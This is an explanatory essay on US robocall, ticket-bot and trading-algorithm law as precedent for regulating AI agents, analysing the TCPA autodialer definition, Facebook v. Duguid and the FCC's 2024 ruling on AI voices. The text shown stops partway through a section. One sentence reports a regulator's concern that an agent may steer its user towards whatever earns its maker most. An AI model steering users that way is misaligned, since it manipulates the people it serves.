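# Robocall and autodialer law as precedent for regulating autonomous AI agents

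## Automated calls, ticket bots, trading algorithms and AI agents: the basic terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person directing each step. For example, someone might ask an agent to buy four tickets for a Saturday concert, phone the venue about wheelchair access, and text the three friends who are coming. Laws on automated conduct long predate software that can do all this. The US Congress restricted machines that dial telephones in 1991 and software that buys up event tickets in 2016, and financial regulators in the United States and Europe have made rules for automated trading. Lawyers and regulators now have to work out which of these rules already apply to AI agents and which offer a pattern for new rules.

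Products on sale in late 2026 can do most of the errand. Grok Bot, an agent for paying subscribers, phones businesses, works through the menus, waits on hold and books appointments, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). Muse, an agent for the general public, opens a browser, fills in forms and pays with a single-use card number, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* (2026) reports that some fans would rather ask an AI for seats than scroll through listings, and SeatGeek and Ticketmaster have rolled out tools for them. In a British trial in November, an agent paid for an order straight from a bank account, as TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes.

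### Actions and outputs

An automated action is something a machine does that affects others, such as dialing a number, placing an order or opening an account. An automated output is content a machine produces that a person hears or reads, such as a synthetic voice or a written message. When the agent in the concert errand phones the venue, the dialing is an action and the voice the box office hears is an output. When it texts the friends, sending the message is an action and the wording is an output. Paying is almost entirely an action, since money moves and nobody has to read anything.

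A rule about an automated system's outputs can miss its actions, and vice versa. A duty to announce that a voice is synthetic would do nothing about an agent that silently buys every seat in the front block, while a limit on automated dialing can cover a call in which a human salesperson speaks every word. Some conduct is both an output and an action. An agent that haggles over a phone bill produces sentences, but if the company agrees to a lower price, those sentences may also have created a new contract for the customer.

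Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from language models as "copilots" that produce content on request to agents as "autopilots" that take actions for the user. A user may not notice this change. ChatGPT Agent, for example, answers questions and operates websites from the same chat window. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, identifies this as a governance problem because users may not foresee which request will have consequences outside the chat.

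### What the machines do

An autodialer, in ordinary speech, is equipment that calls telephone numbers without a person pressing the keys. Early machines could generate the numbers themselves, either at random or by counting upwards (555-0001, 555-0002), and then play a recording or pass the call to a salesperson. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* defines an autodialer more narrowly, as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. The calls were a nuisance and intruded on people's privacy. Calling at random costs the caller very little, and it reaches people at home, people with unlisted numbers, hospital rooms and emergency lines. Many early mobile customers also paid by the minute for calls they received. Congress responded with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), still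 the main federal law on robocalls, which are calls made with an autodialer or with an artificial or prerecorded voice.

A ticket bot is software that buys event tickets faster, and in larger numbers, than a person could. A typical one monitors the sale page, sends a burst of requests the moment the sale opens, holds the best seats, and fills in names, addresses and card details from a prepared list. Ticket sellers commonly limit each customer to a few tickets and set puzzles meant to tell people from software. The bot's operator evades the limit with many accounts and cards, solves the puzzles with a program or cheap human labor, and resells the tickets at a profit. Fans then find the tickets gone or pay the reseller's price. The complaint is about fairness, since bots don't change the number of seats.

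A trading algorithm is a program that decides features of an order on a financial market, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares might use one to split the sale into small orders through the day, to avoid pushing the price down. Other programs continuously offer to buy and sell, and revise their prices many times a second. A faulty program can make errors just as quickly. Programs also react to each other, so one program's selling can set off more selling before anyone understands what is happening. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered much of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators worry that trading algorithms can harm the whole market, including investors who never used one.

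AI agents work out more for themselves than any of these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that receive goals in everyday language and can use tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises the plan. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, contrasts agents, which sense, decide and act, with traditional automation, which follows predefined rules, and chatbots, which mainly generate responses. If the concert has sold out, a ticket bot stops or tries again. An agent might look for a second date, check the friends' calendars and ask the user whether Sunday would do.

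The categories overlap, though. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing a restaurant, which may use a simple scraping program (one that copies web pages in bulk) to collect the reviews. An agent could similarly operate an autodialer or a ticket bot, and a law about that tool would then apply regardless of who or what was operating it.

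Interest in regulating agents comes from several concerns rather than a single scandal. The CMA worries that mistakes cost more once software can spend money, that an agent may steer its user towards whatever earns its maker most, and that people may stop checking what agents do. Kolt adds a problem of authority. If a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, it is unclear which methods the user has approved, or whether the agent may pass parts of the job to other agents.

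### How widely people use agents

Estimates of how many people use AI agents depend heavily on the question asked. CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds* reports a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human involvement, and 10% had used an agent to buy something. These figures look high beside Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026), which reported in September that agents were popular with programmers but had "yet to catch on widely". EY seems to define autonomous AI broadly. Its results also include AI that refills shopping carts or handles banking tasks (11%) and driverless vehicles (9%), which are quite different from a personal assistant that phones the box office.

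In February 2026, 51% of US adults said in the Pew Research Center's survey *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) that they did not use AI chatbots at all. Agents were probably no more widely used than chatbots, so probably only a minority of US adults used them for most of 2026. The products were changing quickly, though. In March the CMA described most consumer deployments as narrow and cautious. By 2 December OpenAI had made its "dots" available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that look for ways to help before the user asks.

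Everyday uses are fairly mundane. A San Francisco business owner in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* recovered $250 by having an agent return online purchases, and saved about 40 minutes by having it book an appointment with the electric company. Many of these products pause for the user's approval. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta, and a dot that notices a price drop starts the refund request only once the user approves. These pauses matter legally when a law depends on how much a person took part in an automated process.

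### Four triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes a law apply. The laws on automated conduct use four triggers, two of which appear in a single sentence of the TCPA. That sentence, as codified in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to call certain kinds of line using an autodialer "or an artificial or prerecorded voice", except in an emergency or with the called person's prior consent.

Equipment triggers a rule when the type of machine used determines whether the rule applies. For example, if a firm sells insurance by having a machine generate mobile numbers at random and dial them, the autodialer half of the ban applies even if a live salesperson does all the talking.

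A rule is triggered by output when it applies because of what the person hears or reads. For example, if a shop assistant looks up one customer's mobile number, dials it by hand and plays a recorded sales message, the recorded voice alone brings the call under the TCPA, even though no autodialer was used.

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) bans getting around the controls that enforce ticket purchase limits. It covers a reseller who uses ten accounts to collect forty tickets when the seller's system allows four per customer. Software that buys only four tickets has not evaded the limit.

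Under the rules on algorithmic trading, an investment firm that lets a computer choose the price and timing of its orders must test and control the system. These duties fall on the operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the system, and they apply once the system is running, even if it has harmed no one.

These triggers apply to the concert errand to different degrees. The agent calls one venue and texts three friends, all at numbers it has a reason to use, so random or sequential dialing is barely relevant. Its synthetic voice on the phone is more likely to bring it under the TCPA. Buying four tickets does not evade the purchase limit, but the agent would be in a different legal position if the user asked for forty. The trading rules would not apply to a personal assistant, although a legislature could impose similar duties on whoever runs one.

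### The kinds of legal source

The law on automated conduct comes from several kinds of document, and they do not carry equal weight.

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The U.S. Code collects the federal ones by subject, so "47 U.S.C. § 227", the usual citation for the TCPA, means section 227 of title 47.
- An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government body makes under powers a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the rules under the TCPA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces separate rules on telemarketing, and the BOTS Act.
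- A declaratory ruling is an agency's formal statement of how existing law applies to a doubtful case. It adds no new text to the statute. The FCC issued one in 2024 to confirm that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the TCPA.
- A court decision settles a dispute and, where the dispute turns on the words of a statute, interprets them. The Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute binds every other US court. A federal appeals court's reading binds the trial courts in its region, and a trial court's reading binds no other court. Judges may also disagree with an agency's interpretation, or strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution.
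- State law applies within one state. A state may often go further than Congress has, unless federal law displaces its rule.

A European Union regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires each state to write its substance into national law.

Terms of service are contracts, which are different from all of the above. PYMNTS reports that Grok Bot's terms make users responsible for the calls, including compliance with robocall and recording laws. Such a clause can divide responsibility between the company and its customer, but it does not bind a regulator or the person who answers the call.

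### Two ways to use an old law

Lawyers normally use "precedent" for a court decision that later courts follow. In a looser sense, an old statute can serve as precedent for a new technology in two ways.

One way to regulate a new technology is direct application, which needs no new law because the wording of existing law already covers the technology. The FCC took this approach in its 2024 ruling on AI voices. The CMA does the same with UK consumer law, which it says applies whether people or AI make the decisions. On 30 October 2026 it joined the UK's financial, data-protection and communications regulators in a statement on how existing frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which the CMA summarizes on its website. Direct application is quick, and enforcers and penalties are already in place. But a legal definition based on one kind of machine may miss a newer machine that does the same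 harm, or cover a harmless one that shares its parts.

The other way is to write a new law that copies the structure of an old one, including its trigger, the person it makes responsible and its penalty. The BOTS Act covers event tickets, so it doesn't protect a shop that limits each customer to one games console. A legislature worried about agents that open fifty accounts to buy fifty consoles could write a similar ban on evading purchase limits for other goods. This takes votes and time, and the new law may repeat the original's faults, which is a reason to look at how each of the older laws has worked in practice.

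Pattison and colleagues urge caution about direct application in particular, arguing that lawmakers should not "unthinkingly" extend rules made for one technology to another that only looks similar. Earlier bots mostly did things no individual user could do, often for a company's private gain, whereas an agent can stay within what its user could do and is entitled to do. They concede that agents can also operate at superhuman scale. They are writing about access to websites, and I think their argument is somewhat weaker for phone calls, because a call interrupts the person receiving it even when the caller's purpose is honest.

 
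A single call about wheelchair access is, all the same, a long way from the random dialing that Congress restricted in 1991.

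## The autodialer definition: regulating the equipment

Congress defined the autodialer in 26 words, and lawyers have since disputed much of the wording. Under the U.S. Code, an autodialer is equipment with the "capacity" to do two things. One is to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called", which the definition qualifies, after a comma, with the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator". The other is to "dial such numbers".

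"Capacity" refers to what a machine can do, which may be more than it did on a particular call. Read literally, the definition covers a dialer that could make up numbers, even if it spent the afternoon calling patients from a dentist's list. To "produce" a number is to create it, and to "store" it is to keep it for later. The random or sequential number generator let early machines make up their own numbers. The word "such" means that the machine has to dial numbers it stored or produced in the required way.

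The definition ignores who is calling, why, and how many calls they make. The ban attached to it covers only calls to emergency lines, hospital and care-home rooms, pagers, mobile phones and any line whose owner pays for incoming calls. A salesperson who uses an autodialer to call ordinary home landlines, and then talks to whoever answers, doesn't break this ban. A separate clause forbids using an autodialer to tie up two or more lines of one business at once.

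The definition suited the machines of 1991. A Senate report from that year, quoted in the Second Circuit's *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advert. Fund Tr., Ltd* (2024), described dialers that called numbers in sequence, tying up every line of a business, and calls that stayed connected long after the person had hung up. A machine counting from 555-0100 to 555-0199 would ring every extension in a hospital that held that block of numbers. The number generator caused the trouble, so it made sense to name it in the definition. Telemarketers soon had less use for number generators, because once they could buy or build lists of likely customers, calling at random was mostly a waste of time.

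### The FCC's attempts to keep up

By the early 2000s many call centers used predictive dialers, which work from a list. The software estimates when a salesperson will finish the current call and dials ahead, so that somebody has just answered when the salesperson comes free. If no salesperson is free, the person who answers hears silence. In 2003 the FCC ruled that a predictive dialer was an autodialer even if it only called numbers from a list, and in 2008 it confirmed this for debt collectors. It reasoned that the basic function, dialing numbers without human intervention, had not changed. Lawyers turned "without human intervention" into a test, under which a system isn't an autodialer if a person has to take part in placing each call.

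The statutory definition does not mention "human intervention." The FCC was trying to keep the law effective. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021) explains that the Commission thought technological change might have made obsolete the technology named in the law, random and sequential number generation.

In 2015 the FCC also read "capacity" broadly, to include a device's potential functions, so equipment could count as an autodialer if someone might later add software that let it autodial. The Commission excluded rotary telephones because the chance of anyone converting one was too remote, but converting a smartphone takes only an app.

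The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down this reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). In a passage quoted by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the judges wrote that it would make nearly every American "a TCPA-violator-in-waiting, if not a violator-in-fact". They gave the example of a woman who gets a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texts a party invitation. If her smartphone counted as an autodialer and the acquaintance hadn't agreed to hear from her, she would have broken federal law. The judges also found that the FCC had contradicted itself, suggesting in one place that an autodialer must generate the numbers and in another that dialing from a list was enough. They thought either view might be permissible, but the FCC could not hold both in the same order.

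Without a usable FCC reading, the appeals courts split over what counted as an autodialer. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, decided in a 2018 case about a gym's promotional texts that equipment that automatically dialed a stored list was an autodialer. The Second and Sixth Circuits later agreed. The Seventh and Eleventh held that an autodialer had to use a number generator, so for a while the same texting system could be illegal in San Francisco and legal in Chicago.

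### Systems that a person partly drives

The human-intervention test gave businesses a reason to put a person back into the process. In a click-to-dial system, software brings up the next number and a worker clicks to place the call. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that one such system was not an autodialer, partly because employees had to press a button to launch each marketing call. Clicking a button every minute for eight hours gives a worker little control, though it does limit the system to a human pace.

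In peer-to-peer texting, a political campaign's volunteer, for example, opens a queue of texts that are already written and addressed, presses send, and moves on to the next. A few dozen volunteers can reach a very large number of people in an evening. The P2P Alliance, an industry group, asked the FCC whether such platforms were autodialers. In June 2020 the Commission's consumer bureau issued a declaratory ruling that the number of texts a platform sends doesn't decide the matter, and that a platform is not an autodialer if it cannot send a text unless a person actively dials each number. The bureau lacked the facts to rule on any particular product and left those decisions to be made case by case.

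Many AI agents stop for their user's approval, and under this ruling the form of that approval would matter a great deal. An agent that drafts 500 texts and waits for a person to send each one resembles the volunteer's queue. If the person presses "send all" once, the agent is doing the dialing, and the ruling offers little protection.

The FCC's 2020 ruling carries less weight in court than it used to. The law firm Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) points to *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that the FCC's interpretations do not bind trial courts in private lawsuits. The holding also applies to the FCC's older orders on predictive dialers, so companies can cite the ruling or the orders but cannot count on a judge to follow them.

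### Facebook v. Duguid

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) ended the split among the appeals courts. In 2014 Noah Duguid started getting texts from Facebook warning that someone had logged in to his account from an unknown browser. He had no Facebook account, though his number may once have belonged to someone who did. He tried to stop the messages, failed, and filed a proposed class action. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA’s Definition of Autodialer* (2021) recounts that the trial court dismissed the case because Duguid didn't claim that Facebook was texting randomly or sequentially generated numbers. The Ninth Circuit revived it under its gym ruling.

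The case depended on which verbs the phrase about a number generator modifies. If it modifies only "produce", any machine that stores numbers and dials them is an autodialer, and Facebook loses. If it also modifies "store", the machine must use a number generator to count as one. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, chose the second reading, which narrowed the law's scope. She relied on the "series-qualifier canon", a presumption that a modifier at the end of a list applies to everything in the list. In her example, as paraphrased in BriefCatch's *Textualism Whiplash*, students whose teacher tells them not to complete or check homework using homework-help websites should understand that they may not use the sites for either purpose. The comma before "using" supported the same reading. Bryan Garner, who argued the case for Duguid, had written a book on legal interpretation with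 the late Justice Antonin Scalia, and Sotomayor quoted it against him.

Duguid's strongest argument was that nobody stores telephone numbers with a number generator, so "store" makes no sense on Facebook's reading. The Court admitted that the phrase was awkward but thought Duguid's alternative was worse. Almost any modern mobile phone can store and dial numbers, so ordinary owners would risk liability for speed dialing or sending an automatic reply. Sotomayor wrote that this would "take a chainsaw" to problems for which Congress "meant to use a scalpel", namely those affecting emergency lines and businesses with consecutive numbers. Duguid might have answered that a phone needs its owner to press something, but the Court also declined to adopt the FCC's human intervention test. It observed in a footnote that every device needs some human intervention, if only from the person who programs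 it, and it declined to decide "how much automation is too much".

Duguid also warned that number generators were "senescent", or already going out of use. The Court replied that this might be true but that judges could not rewrite the statute to update it. Duguid also predicted a torrent of robocalls, and the Court replied that its decision did not affect the separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices.

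The Supreme Court held that a machine counts as an autodialer only if it can store telephone numbers with a random or sequential number generator, or produce them with one. All nine justices agreed that Facebook should win, but Samuel Alito wrote separately. He objected to treating the series-qualifier canon, which applies a phrase at the end of a list to every item in the list, as a rule of grammar, because many ordinary sentences break it. In one of his examples, a man "relaxes and exercises vigorously", and readers understand that only the exercise is vigorous. Alito's point matters for anyone drafting a new law, because a phrase at the end of a list can be read to cover more or fewer items than the drafter meant.

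Amanda Shanor noted at once, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, that after the decision the autodialer ban no longer covered predictive dialing, by then the dominant technology, even when the dialing drew on the mass of data companies collect about consumers.

### Footnote 7 and the cases since

Plaintiffs next relied on the seventh footnote of the *Duguid* opinion. To show that a device could use a random number generator to store numbers, the Court had said that an autodialer might use one to decide the order in which it picks numbers from a "preproduced list". Many texting systems do something similar with customer lists. If randomly ordering a list is enough to make a system an autodialer, the definition again covers most of the equipment that *Duguid* excluded.

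The appeals courts have rejected this reading. In the Ninth Circuit's *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), David Borden had entered his phone number on a website to get a life insurance quote and then received marketing texts. He argued that eFinancial's software used a sequential number generator to give each customer record an ID and to decide whom to text next. The court held that the generator must generate telephone numbers. The definition mentions telephone numbers at the start and again at the end, in "dial such numbers", and the judges did not believe that Congress meant a different kind of number in between. They also traced footnote 7 to an industry group's brief about old patents and found that the "preproduced list" in the brief consisted of numbers that a machine had generated at random or in sequence.

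The plaintiff in *Soliman* had signed up for Subway's offers by text. She replied STOP to an offer of free chips and got a confirmation, but received another offer four days after the first. The Second Circuit conceded that the words of the definition "are no model of clarity" but reached the same conclusion as the Ninth Circuit, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. It gave weight to the statute's purpose. A list of people who gave their own numbers won't contain the fire department's, and it is unlikely to contain twenty consecutive lines at one company. In *Beal v. Outfield Brew House* (2022), the Eighth Circuit considered a system called Txt Live, in which staff filtered a customer database, chose how many people to text and pressed send. The software shuffled the contacts, which does not "produce" a telephone number, and the law firm Troutman reports that the court compared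 this to shuffling a deck of cards.

In *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022), a case about a student-loan company's calls to a borrower's relatives, the Third Circuit instead asked whether the calls had used a random or sequential number generator. They had not, since Navient dialed from curated lists. This approach avoids most of the trouble with "capacity" because a machine's unused abilities no longer matter.

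The losing side's position has some merit. Federal trial courts in Colorado and western Texas have accepted that using a generator to pick from a list can be enough, and a Ninth Circuit judge, Lawrence VanDyke, followed *Borden* as precedent while doubting its logic. In September 2025 a Third Circuit panel threw out a claim over texts from the National Republican Congressional Committee. According to TCPAWorld's *FORCE OF PRECEDENT* (2025), the judges acknowledged that the plaintiff was drawing on *Duguid*'s own words but held that they were bound by *Panzarella*, which only the full court could overrule. TCPAWorld is a blog by lawyers who defend companies in these cases, yet it repeatedly describes the majority position as going beyond what the Supreme Court held. But ordinary databases number their records in sequence, so if any number generator is enough, nearly every business that texts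 its customers has an autodialer, and the Court's worry about smartphones returns.

Most trial judges now apply the majority view early and firmly. In February 2026 a court in southern Texas dismissed an autodialer claim against the debt collector TrueAccord, restoring what TCPAWorld's *Implausible ATDS Claims Against Debt Collector Tossed* (2026) calls the traditional rule that debt collectors don't plausibly dial at random. In August a Missouri court ruled on the claims of a woman who had asked a basement company for a quote and then received dozens of calls and texts. She described rotating caller IDs, identical messages, and a click and a pause before anyone spoke. TCPAWorld's *NOT AN AUTODIALER* (2026) reports that this was not enough, because she had to allege that the system generated the numbers it dialed, and she had given the company hers. Her claim that the company had ignored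 her request to stop survived. The National Law Review reports one exception to the trend, a court that thought it too early to dismiss an autodialer claim over text messages. Suits under the TCPA rose in 2026, but autodialer suits fell to near their lowest level.

### State laws on "selection" and "dialing"

Some states have written definitions that don't mention number generators. In 2021 Florida barred sales calls and texts that involve "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers", unless the recipient has agreed in writing. This wording covered systems that only selected numbers or only dialed them, and class actions quickly followed. A company could face a claim if its software sorted customers by age and its staff then called them by hand, or if its staff picked each number and a computer dialed it.

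In 2023 Florida's legislature changed "or" to "and", so the law now covers only systems that both select and dial numbers. It also limited the ban to unsolicited calls, which leaves out most calls to a firm's existing customers, and required people who object to texts to reply STOP and wait 15 days before suing. Other states had already begun copying the 2021 version. Oklahoma's 2022 act and Maryland's 2023 act both used "selection or dialing". In 2025 Texas instead extended its telephone solicitation law to text messages. That law's coverage depends mainly on whether the call or text is a sales pitch, so the kind of machine matters much less.

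These laws apply only to sales calls, while the federal TCPA's autodialer clause applies to almost any call. But the laws describe what a system does, so they don't go out of date when engineers replace a component.

### An agent that texts 10,000 customers

Suppose a furniture chain gives an AI agent a list of 60,000 past customers and asks it to win some of them back. The agent reads the purchase records, picks 10,000 people, writes each of them a text about something they once bought, and sends the messages through a commercial texting service. None of the recipients has consented. Is the agent an autodialer?

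The "equipment" is probably the agent together with the texting service and the computers they run on. An argument that software isn't equipment is unlikely to succeed, because courts have for years considered whether texting platforms are autodialers.

A plaintiff's best argument against the furniture chain concerns the word "capacity." An agent that can write and run code could generate a million random phone numbers in seconds, which would satisfy the capacity requirement under the FCC's 2015 reading. The Congressional Research Service attributes a narrower reading to the Second, Third and D.C. Circuits, which considers only what the device could do at the time of the call. Whether the agent had the capacity under that reading is arguable, because it needs only a different instruction to autodial, whereas a smartphone needs a new app. The Supreme Court left the meaning of "capacity" open.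 The argument wouldn't help the plaintiff in the Third Circuit, because the chain's texts did not use the agent's ability to generate random numbers.

For the "store or produce" requirement, the agent stores the numbers but does not produce them, because it got them from the chain, which got them from its customers. Under *Beal*, choosing 10,000 people out of 60,000 does not count as producing numbers.

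The agent chose people by reading their records rather than at random. But the software that made those choices did, in a literal sense, use a "random or sequential number generator," because language models usually write by making a weighted random draw among likely next words, and that draw relies on a random number generator. A plaintiff could make this argument in the courts in Colorado or western Texas that accept list-picking. It fails in the Ninth or Second Circuit, because the draw generates words and choices, never telephone numbers. That result is also more sensible, since operators can reduce the randomness to almost nothing with a single setting, and it would be strange if that setting decided whether the same 10,000 texts were lawful.

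The remaining requirement is to "dial such numbers". The Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Howard v. RNCC* that a text counts as a call under this part of the TCPA, according to the lawyer Eric Troutman's *ODDBALL* (2026). The Seventh Circuit disagrees only about a different part of the act, which covers Do Not Call suits. So the agent dials, but it doesn't dial "such" numbers, because no generator stored or produced them.

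The agent therefore probably falls outside the federal definition. It also doesn't cause the harms of 1991, since no fire station is on the list. But 10,000 people still receive an unwanted text, which is what most of them would complain about.

The result may differ under state law. The agent would fall within the "selection or dialing" wording that Oklahoma and Maryland enacted, subject to those acts' exemptions. Florida's narrower wording requires both selection and dialing to be automated, which helped companies that had a person choose the list or press the button. It helps a company that uses an agent much less, because the agent does both. The furniture chain might still fall outside Florida's law because it is texting its own past customers, but a chain that bought its list from a data broker probably would not.

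### An agent that invents the numbers

If the chain has no list and asks its agent to find new customers in Boise, the agent might write a short program that counts upwards from 208-555-0100 and texts each number. This is an autodialer on any reading of the definition, because the program generates sequential numbers and the system texts them. It can also cause the harms of older autodialers, since it may text a nurses' station or every phone in one office.

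The answer is less clear if the agent writes no program and the language model itself types out numbers that look like Boise numbers. The statute doesn't define "random". The model generates numbers by chance, but patterns in its training text make some far more likely than others. The chain's lawyers would say that a text predictor is not a number generator and that *Duguid* forbids judges to update the definition. A court would more likely find that the agent is covered, because it makes up telephone numbers without any information about whose they are, and the Supreme Court gave heavy weight to the danger of hitting emergency lines at random. No appeals court has yet ruled on the point.

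An agent that misdials a box office by one digit and reaches a stranger has produced a number that nobody gave it. But people misdial too, and a court would be unlikely to treat such a mistake as a number generator.

In all of these cases, the practical difficulty would be proving where the number came from. The person in Boise sees one text and cannot tell whether the number came from a list, a counting program or a language model's guess. The agent's logs would show which, but the operator holds them, and a plaintiff normally gets such records only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. Under the Missouri court's approach, a plaintiff who cannot say how the machine got the number may never reach that stage.

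## Artificial voices: regulating what the called person hears

People who get an unwanted call can hear the voice, but they usually can't find out how the caller got their number. The TCPA's second trigger depends on the voice. It applies whatever equipment dialed the number, because the statute joins it to the autodialer trigger with an "or".

The TCPA restricts calls that use an artificial voice, whether or not the caller uses an autodialer. A scammer who dials a grandmother's mobile by hand and plays her a plea for bail money in her grandson's cloned voice, a synthetic copy of his real one, has broken the law. Contrary to the statute, the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) states that a scam call in a cloned voice would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialer. That also conflicts with the FCC's draft order *Rules and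 Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), whose definition of a robocall includes "any call made using an artificial or prerecorded voice message".

The voice ban also protects every line that the autodialer ban does, and a separate clause that applies only to voices adds home landlines. The table leaves out the Do Not Call rules and assumes there is no emergency.

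| Line called | Autodialer, then a live person talks | Artificial or recorded voice |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Home landline | No consent needed | Needs consent, unless an FCC exemption applies |
| Ordinary business landline | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Emergency line or hospital room | Needs consent | Needs consent |

The exemptions for home landlines are broad. Since 1992 the FCC has allowed recorded calls that have no commercial purpose, and commercial ones that contain no advertisement, though it now limits how many a caller may make. A political campaign can therefore play a recorded message to a home landline without consent, but not to a mobile. For this reason the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC in August 2026 to waive the consent rule for political calls to mobiles.

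### Recorded clips with a person at the controls

The statute doesn't define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". A recording that plays from start to finish clearly qualifies without a definition. The first hard case was the soundboard, software that lets a call-center worker listen to the person on the line and reply by clicking short recorded clips, such as "That's great!" or "Can I ask you a few quick questions?" The worker can often break in and speak as well. Companies liked soundboards because a worker with a heavy accent could sound like a native speaker, and because everyone stuck to the script.

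The FTC, which has its own telemarketing rule, changed its position on soundboard calls, in which a worker plays recorded clips to the person called. In 2009 its staff told one company that these were not prerecorded calls, since a real person was taking part. The staff withdrew that advice in 2016. Some call centers had workers running several conversations at once, and people were complaining that the replies didn't fit what they had said.

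The FCC considered the same question under the TCPA in 2020, when NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies asked it to exempt soundboard calls. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), a draft notice, recounts their argument that a soundboard call was the functional equivalent of a conversation between two people. The FCC rejected this argument because the statute bans starting a call with a recorded voice, even if a worker chooses the recording, and has no exception for "functional equivalents". It also found that the companies had not shown that soundboards performed as well as a live person.

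The factual ground mattered for AI because, if the only problem with a soundboard was that it held a poor conversation, a machine that conversed well might deserve different treatment. The 2023 draft asked whether the Commission should consider AI's potential to function like a live agent.

### Text messages have no voice

A text message counts as a "call" under this part of the TCPA, so some plaintiffs argued that a mass text could also use a "prerecorded voice." Lucine Trim made this argument about marketing texts in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), relying on the figurative sense of "voice" as a medium of expression, as when a newspaper is called the voice of a town. The Ninth Circuit held that the TCPA uses the word in its ordinary sense, which requires an audible sound.

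*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2024) nonetheless described the voice ban as covering "robocalls and robotexts". In the states under the Ninth Circuit, the ban does not cover ordinary written texts.

If the furniture chain's AI agent phones 10,000 past customers on their mobiles and reads out a personal offer, every call needs consent. The voice rule doesn't apply if the agent texts them the same words, and the autodialer definition probably doesn't cover the texts either. Some difference makes sense because a spoken call is more intrusive, but the chain can avoid the voice rule just by switching to texts.

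### The February 2024 ruling

The FCC ruled on AI voices within three months of opening its inquiry. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a declaratory ruling released on 8 February, classifies voices made with voice cloning and similar tools as artificial "because a person is not speaking them", whether or not they copy a real person's voice.

The ruling also classifies recordings played by AI as a "prerecorded voice", so a system that mixes recorded clips with generated sentences meets the trigger on both grounds, artificial and prerecorded.

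The ruling also rejects the live-agent argument, stating that the TCPA allows no exception for technology that claims to be equivalent to a live agent. The Commission relied on its soundboard decision, which treated a recording as a recording even when a human picks it. By the same reasoning, a synthetic voice is still synthetic when software picks the words. The Commission did not rely on the factual ground it gave in 2020, that soundboards hadn't been shown to work as well as people. On the FCC's reading, an AI caller would need consent even if it were quicker, politer and better informed than any salesperson.

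Under the ruling, a caller using an AI voice needs the called person's prior consent, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. The message must identify whoever is responsible for the call, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out. These duties apply only to outbound calls.

The FCC acknowledged that some AI calls won't deceive or annoy anyone, and reasoned that people can choose which to accept. It also quoted Congress's finding that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". I find the second point weaker than the first. Congress made that finding in 1991 about machines that couldn't respond to speech. A conversational agent can answer a question or end the call when asked, which removes part of the nuisance. The call is still an interruption, though, and firms can repeat it much more cheaply because they no longer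 need one worker per conversation.

No commenter opposed the FCC's conclusions, and 26 state attorneys general supported them. The decision was therefore quick, but nobody pressed the Commission on harder cases. Suppose a scammer speaks live into software that makes him sound like the called person's grandson. The ruling's reason for calling a voice artificial doesn't quite fit, because a person is speaking. Yet the ruling also says that cloning is covered because it "artificially simulates a human voice", which does fit. Live translation raises the same difficulty without the fraud, as when a customer speaks English and the person who answers hears a synthetic voice speaking Spanish. JD Supra's commentary on the ruling takes the test to be whether a real person is speaking in real time, which would leave both callers outside the voice ban. A court that asked what the called person heard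 would probably apply the ban to both.

### What the headline got wrong

The FCC (2024) announced the ruling in a press release titled "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". Swenson (2024), in *FCC bans AI-generated voices in robocalls that can deceive voters*, reported for the Associated Press that the Commission had "outlawed" such calls.

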